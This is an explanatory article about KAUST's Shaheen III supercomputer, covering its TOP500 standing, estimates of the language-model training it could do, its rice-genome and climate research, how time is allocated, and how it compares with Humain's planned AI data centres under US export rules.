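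Shaheen III's GPU partition appears to have fallen from 22nd to 24th in the November 2026 TOP500 list, an inference from the new entries above it. The number of machines with at least 100 petaflop/s rose from 25 to 27, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Two new machines, both faster than the GPU partition, account for the increase. South Korea's HANGANG, which uses the same type of superchip, entered at 12th with a score of 342.6 petaflop/s. The US government's Lux entered at 14th, as Roach reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

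### "Most powerful in the Middle East"

In November 2025, KAUST described Shaheen III as the most powerful supercomputer in the Middle East. This was true on the TOP500 list and probably remained true through 2026, since neither of the two systems that entered the list above it in November is in the region. The GPU partition ranked 17th on the HPCG list in June 2026, ahead of every other Middle Eastern machine there. KAUST's user guide more cautiously describes the partition as the region's fastest "at the time of installation".

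But the claim holds only among machines whose owners submit results to the TOP500, which "by no means encapsulates the entire HPC market" (The Next Platform, 2025). A company that rents out GPUs has little reason to take part, because it would have to take the whole cluster away from customers to run the test, and publishing the score would show competitors roughly how many chips it has.

Most new AI hardware now goes into clusters of this kind. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips in use worldwide are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. KAUST's 2,800 GPUs are about one five-thousandth of that. The TOP500's organisers also see growth moving to "AI factories", according to the same article. Humain and other companies are building such data centres in the Gulf, and a large one could be several times larger than Shaheen III without appearing on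 the list.

### What the partition could train

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in its training text, according to a common rule of thumb. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^12, or 4.8 × 10^22, operations.

No training run reaches the rated speed of its GPUs, because they are idle for part of the time while data moves from memory or between GPUs. It is reasonable to assume 40 per cent of the rated speed, since Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,384 H100s. At 40 per cent of 989 teraflop/s each, 2,800 GPUs perform about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, or 9.6 × 10^22 a day.

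The default limit is 64 GPUs per user, so few researchers will have access to the whole partition. At the same efficiency, 64 GPUs perform about 2.2 × 10^21 operations a day.

| Training run | Operations | Whole partition | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^22 | 12 hours | 22 days |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | about 3 × 10^23 | 3 days | 4.5 months |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.5 days | 11 months |
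| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 14 years | over 600 years |

KAUST could have trained GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, in less than a week, but a frontier model of 2025 is far out of reach. The figure for Grok 4 is an estimate by Epoch AI, but an error of a factor of two or so would not change this conclusion. Leading models of 2026 have probably used even more computation. Training in 8-bit numbers could at best halve the times in the table.

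A trillion tokens is a modest amount of training text by current standards. Meta trained its eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and a KAUST researcher with 64 GPUs would need most of a year to repeat that run.

In practice, the run would also take longer than 22 days. Jobs in the default queue stop after 24 hours, according to KAUST, so the researcher would have to restart the training at least 21 times and might have to queue each time. Before each stop, the program would save the state of the model, about 110 gigabytes, to disk. A user's standard allowance of 10 terabytes has room for about 90 copies.

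KSL allocates whole nodes, so even a test that needs one GPU occupies four. The limit of 64 GPUs is 16 nodes, and 43 users could each use that many at the same time.

The limit is much less of an obstacle to fine-tuning, in which researchers adapt someone else's trained model with a smaller body of text. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, for example Arabic medical records or papers on desalination, would take 64 GPUs about half an hour.

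## Research on the machine and its share of Saudi computing in 2026

The two best-known results from Shaheen III, on rice and the global climate, date from 2024, when it had only its CPU partition. Both relied on other supercomputers for much of the published work.

### Rice genomes

Plant breeders compare the DNA of thousands of rice plants to find the differences behind traits such as tolerance of flooding. Many of these differences are changes to a single letter of DNA, called single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs). In *A high-performance computational workflow to accelerate GATK SNP detection*, Zhou, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024) report that their consortium once used GATK, a standard program, to find the SNPs in about 3,000 plants, which took almost six months.

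Their new version, HPC-GVCW, mainly speeds up the merging of results for all the plants, a step that GATK ran on a single node. HPC-GVCW cuts each chromosome into chunks, sends them to different nodes and joins them at the end.

In a test with 30 plants, merging with the old method took 9.5 hours and used 304 core-hours. With chunks of 10,000 letters on 2,342 nodes, it took two minutes but used 2,511 core-hours. With chunks of five million letters on eight nodes, it used 63 core-hours, and Zhou and colleagues recommend that chunk size.

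The whole program then processed 3,024 plants in 94 hours on 30,000 cores of Shaheen II, not Shaheen III. About 86 per cent of the SNPs it found matched earlier results. Using 16 reference genomes instead of one, the team also found about 2.3 million SNPs in DNA that the standard reference lacks. It identified 180 plants with a gene variant that helps rice survive flooding.

A later run on Shaheen III covered 20,000 rice genomes and won an award from Tabor Communications (2024), a publisher of supercomputing news. The award citation gives no running time. If each plant took as many core-hours as on Shaheen II, 20,000 genomes would take about 19 million core-hours, or 21 hours on Shaheen III's entire CPU partition. The real figure may be lower, since the newer cores are faster. KAUST quotes Kathiresan as saying that the program can process 3,000 genomes within 24 hours. The university's researchers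 have also used it to link Hassawi rice, a Saudi variety that tolerates drought and salt, to a group that includes varieties from Australia, India and parts of Southeast Asia.

### The climate prize

KSL's other early success is the 2024 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, according to *Shaheen III Access*, a set of slides for users (Hadri, 2025). A team from KAUST and partner institutions won the prize for a climate emulator.

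A climate model uses physics to calculate conditions such as wind and temperature in each cell of a grid. Researchers run it many times to see the range of possible weather, and the output can fill petabytes. An emulator is a statistical model that learns from a few of these runs and then produces new weather with similar statistics, which takes less computing and storage. The winning team broke each global map into wave patterns of different sizes, as a sound can be broken into tones, and modelled how the strengths of the waves vary together.

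According to *Boosting Earth System Model Outputs And Saving PetaBytes in their Storage* (2024), the emulator has 28 times the spatial resolution of earlier ones and 8,760 times the temporal resolution. The second figure reflects a change from yearly to hourly values, since a year has 8,760 hours.

The record speeds came from four other machines: 976 petaflop/s on Frontier in the United States, 739 on Alps in Switzerland, 375 on Summit and 243 on Leonardo, according to the paper's abstract. The team ran the program on those machines' GPUs and used low precision wherever it did little harm. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which ran Frontier and Summit, writes that the team also "made extensive use" of Shaheen III, and KAUST lists it among the machines used to demonstrate the emulator. The prize is a success for KAUST's researchers but weak evidence of what Shaheen III can do.

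On Alps, the team used 7,744 GH200 superchips, the type that KAUST was still waiting for, and each averaged about 95 teraflop/s. At that rate, KAUST's 2,800 superchips would reach about 270 petaflop/s, more than Leonardo did, so the group could now do large runs of this kind at KAUST.

### The GPU partition's first year

Papers from 2026 that name the GPU partition are hard to find, on language models or any other subject, though some may exist. KSL asks users to thank "Shaheen III" in their publications but does not ask them to name the partition they used, and research begun in early 2026 could easily take a year or more to appear.

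Researchers have trained language models on similar public machines. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how researchers in Switzerland trained Apertus on Alps. France's Jean Zay, which has a partition of 1,456 H100s, is closer to Shaheen III in size. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), training Lucie, a seven-billion-parameter model, there on some 2.3 trillion tokens took about three months and 574,564 GPU-hours. Those GPU-hours were about 5 per cent of the partition's yearly budget.

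The same number of GPU-hours would occupy all of KAUST's superchips for eight and a half days, or 64 of them for just over a year. That number is about eight times what Lucie would have needed if the chips had run at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Real projects can evidently use far more GPU-hours than such estimates suggest, perhaps because of slow settings, test runs and restarts.

When KAUST announced the GPU partition in November 2025, it listed several uses:

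- **Arabic language models**, small and large, that reflect the language and culture of the Arab world.
- **A "digital twin" of the Arabian Peninsula**, which would simulate air, sea and land together. For example, the simulated wind would drive the sea currents that carry an oil spill.
- **Satellite and aerial monitoring** of wildlife, nature reserves, water and crops, especially dates and wheat.
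- **An "AIChemist"**, a robotic laboratory that would run day and night to discover materials and improve chemical processes.
- **Medical AI**, including the diagnosis of rare diseases in the Saudi population, medical imaging and research on autism.

KAUST does not seem to have published any results from these plans that it credits to the GPU partition. The first two plans extend its earlier research on Arabic models, including AceGPT, and on the Red Sea and the regional climate. Those two plans also have the greatest need for a large machine. The robotic laboratory will probably depend more on how fast its robots can make and test samples, and the rare-disease work on how many patients' records researchers can obtain.

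### How researchers get time

A KAUST professor with a first project or a new program can apply for a development project of two million core-hours on the CPU partition. That equals a little over two hours on the whole partition, or 14 months on one node. KSL's scientists check that the program is ready to run.

Larger "production" projects also need a scientific review and the approval of the university's allocation committee, which meets monthly. To extend a project, its leader submits a progress report and a list of publications. Hadri's slides list 58 faculty members who lead projects, in fields from combustion to plant science.

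Development projects are for KAUST faculty only, so outside organisations have to apply for a production project and go through the screening and paperwork described earlier. It is not clear whether they can use the GPUs, because KAUST mentioned only its own faculty in its announcement.

Shaheen III's CPU partition can supply about 7.8 billion core-hours a year, nearly as many as researchers used on Shaheen II over its lifetime.

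Although the university had 2,800 superchips on campus, by June 2026 it was also renting the 128 GPUs of the Orix cloud service, half of which were H200s. KAUST offers Orix "for a limited period". Research groups can reserve GPUs, and others can run jobs on idle ones, though the system may interrupt those jobs at any time. Applicants must explain why the equipment on campus is inadequate.

KAUST does not say why it rents Orix. Orix adds less than 5 per cent to the number of GPUs, so a general shortage is probably not the reason. Orix may be meant for jobs that are poorly suited to Shaheen III. An H200 has about 50 per cent more memory than KAUST's GPUs, and H100 and H200 servers normally have x86 processors, so users would not have to adapt their software to Arm. Orix also has a simpler login, which uses a cryptographic key.

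### Humain's chips and plans

The US licence that Humain received in November 2025 allows it chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided it meets "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). That is up to 12.5 times as many chips as KAUST has, and each is much faster. In 16-bit arithmetic, the licensed chips would have roughly 30 times the capacity of Shaheen III's GPU partition, or 60 times if the US government counts each GB300 as a module with two GPUs.

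So far, Humain has installed much less than it has announced.

| System | Status in late 2026 | AI chips | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaheen III, GPU partition | installed | 2,800 | 2 |
| Humain's AI cloud, first Nvidia B300s | in use | not published | not published |
| Humain, further B300s | planned from the last quarter of 2026 | about 6,000 | 14 |
| Humain, Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | planned for mid-2027 | about 21,000 | 70 |
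| Humain and DataVolt, Neom | under construction | not published | 100 |
| Humain, Al-Saad site in Riyadh | out to tender | not published | 100 |
| Humain, all sites | target for 2030 | not published | 1,900 |

The figure for Shaheen III is the power it drew in a test, while the others are capacities, so the comparison is rough.

Humain launched its cloud in September 2026, with the Saudi Ministry of Commerce among the first customers. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* reported that more than 90 per cent of the cloud was already in use and that Humain planned about 35 MW for mid-2027. A month later, Humain announced an 84 MW expansion. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) cites a report that 50 MW of this would go to an unnamed American customer. The remaining 34 MW is probably the same capacity as the 35 MW planned earlier,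 since the figures are so close.

The 6,000 B300s alone would have about five times the GPU partition's capacity for AI training. Humain also has a deal with AMD, worth $10 billion according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*, but the number of AMD chips it is running is not public.

Some of Humain's schedules have slipped or conflict with each other. In October 2025 Humain was building two 100 MW data centres, one in Riyadh and one in Dammam, due to open in early 2026. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that a year later the company was still looking for a contractor for 100 MW in Riyadh, at an estimated $1 billion. This may be a separate site.

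Humain and the developer DataVolt began building an AI campus at Neom, the planned city on the Red Sea, in August 2026. They expect the first 100 MW in 2028, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the campus will open in phases from late 2027. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed only a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW.

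Saudi Arabia's data centres of all kinds had a capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, according to Hancock (2026, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*). Shaheen III's two partitions draw about 7.3 MW in total at full load, or 1.6 per cent of that capacity.

The kingdom's other big user of supercomputers is Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which uses them to turn recordings of underground sound waves into images of rock layers. Its Dammam-7 entered the TOP500 in tenth place in November 2020, with 22.4 petaflop/s, and Shaheen III's CPU partition passed it three years later. Aramco may have faster machines that it has not submitted to the list. It owns 49 per cent of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

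### Washington, electricity and war

Semafor reported in September 2026 that Humain, to get its licences, had agreed not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its chips. It is still allowed to run Chinese open models for customers. The same week, it presented humain-m3, a 428-billion-parameter Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax. It is not clear from public reports where MiniMax trained the model. If MiniMax used Humain's chips, Humain may have broken the agreement, depending on whether an Arabic model made for a Saudi client counts as Chinese.

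The US rule that eased chip exports to the United Arab Emirates in July 2026 exempts only certain recipients from licences, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. The exempt recipients are government agencies, some American AI companies, and G42 and its subsidiary Core42. G42 and Core42 will lose the exemption if they have not become US companies by 10 April 2027. Other recipients can apply to join the list.

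Saudi Arabia still needs licences. If it gets an exemption like the Emirati one, KAUST might not benefit, because the Emirati rule excludes state-owned companies and bodies that merely receive government grants. A university would probably have to apply by name.

Electricity may come to limit Saudi computing more than chips do. *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) reports a national target of 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, which may require 2.5 to 5 gigawatts of extra generating capacity. New sites also need substations and batteries. In November 2026 Humain signed loan agreements for up to $667 million with a state infrastructure fund. Up to $293 million is for GPUs that would use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for grid connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt.

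War is a risk too. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Humain says that the war between the United States and Iran has not delayed its plans. Amazon could move customers' work to other regions, but KAUST has no second machine of comparable size.

### What a university machine adds

One view is that Shaheen III is mostly for prestige. KAUST publicised its rank in the TOP500, but industry is far ahead in AI computing and the gap is growing. The university listed Arabic language models first among the machine's uses. Ten months later, according to Middle East AI News, Humain had a model with the highest average score on seven Arabic benchmarks among the frontier models Humain tested. A student who needs a few GPUs could rent them.

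The opposing view is that a university machine supports work that has no customer, and trains people. The KAUST Supercomputing Lab says it runs courses and talks, including one by an Nvidia engineer in February 2026 on training models in low precision. Graduates who have run programs on hundreds of nodes are useful to Humain and Aramco, but there are no published figures on how many go to work there.

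Open research is a better argument, though the evidence for it so far comes from Europe. The makers of Apertus and Lucie released their training data and code along with the models, so that others can study how the models were made. Humain plans to release humain-m3's parameters, which would let KAUST's researchers adapt the model. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the parameters would fit in the GPU memory of ten superchips, well within the limit of 64 per user.

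The case for Shaheen III is clearest in simulation. Nvidia designed the B300 for AI, and each GPU performs only a little over 1 teraflop/s of 64-bit arithmetic, compared with up to 67 for the Hopper GPU. Even if Humain installed every chip its licence allows, it would have less 64-bit speed than KAUST's GPU partition. Programmers can emulate 64-bit arithmetic on low-precision units, but this does not yet suit every program. For now, researchers simulating the Red Sea or a flame would gain little from Humain's B300s.
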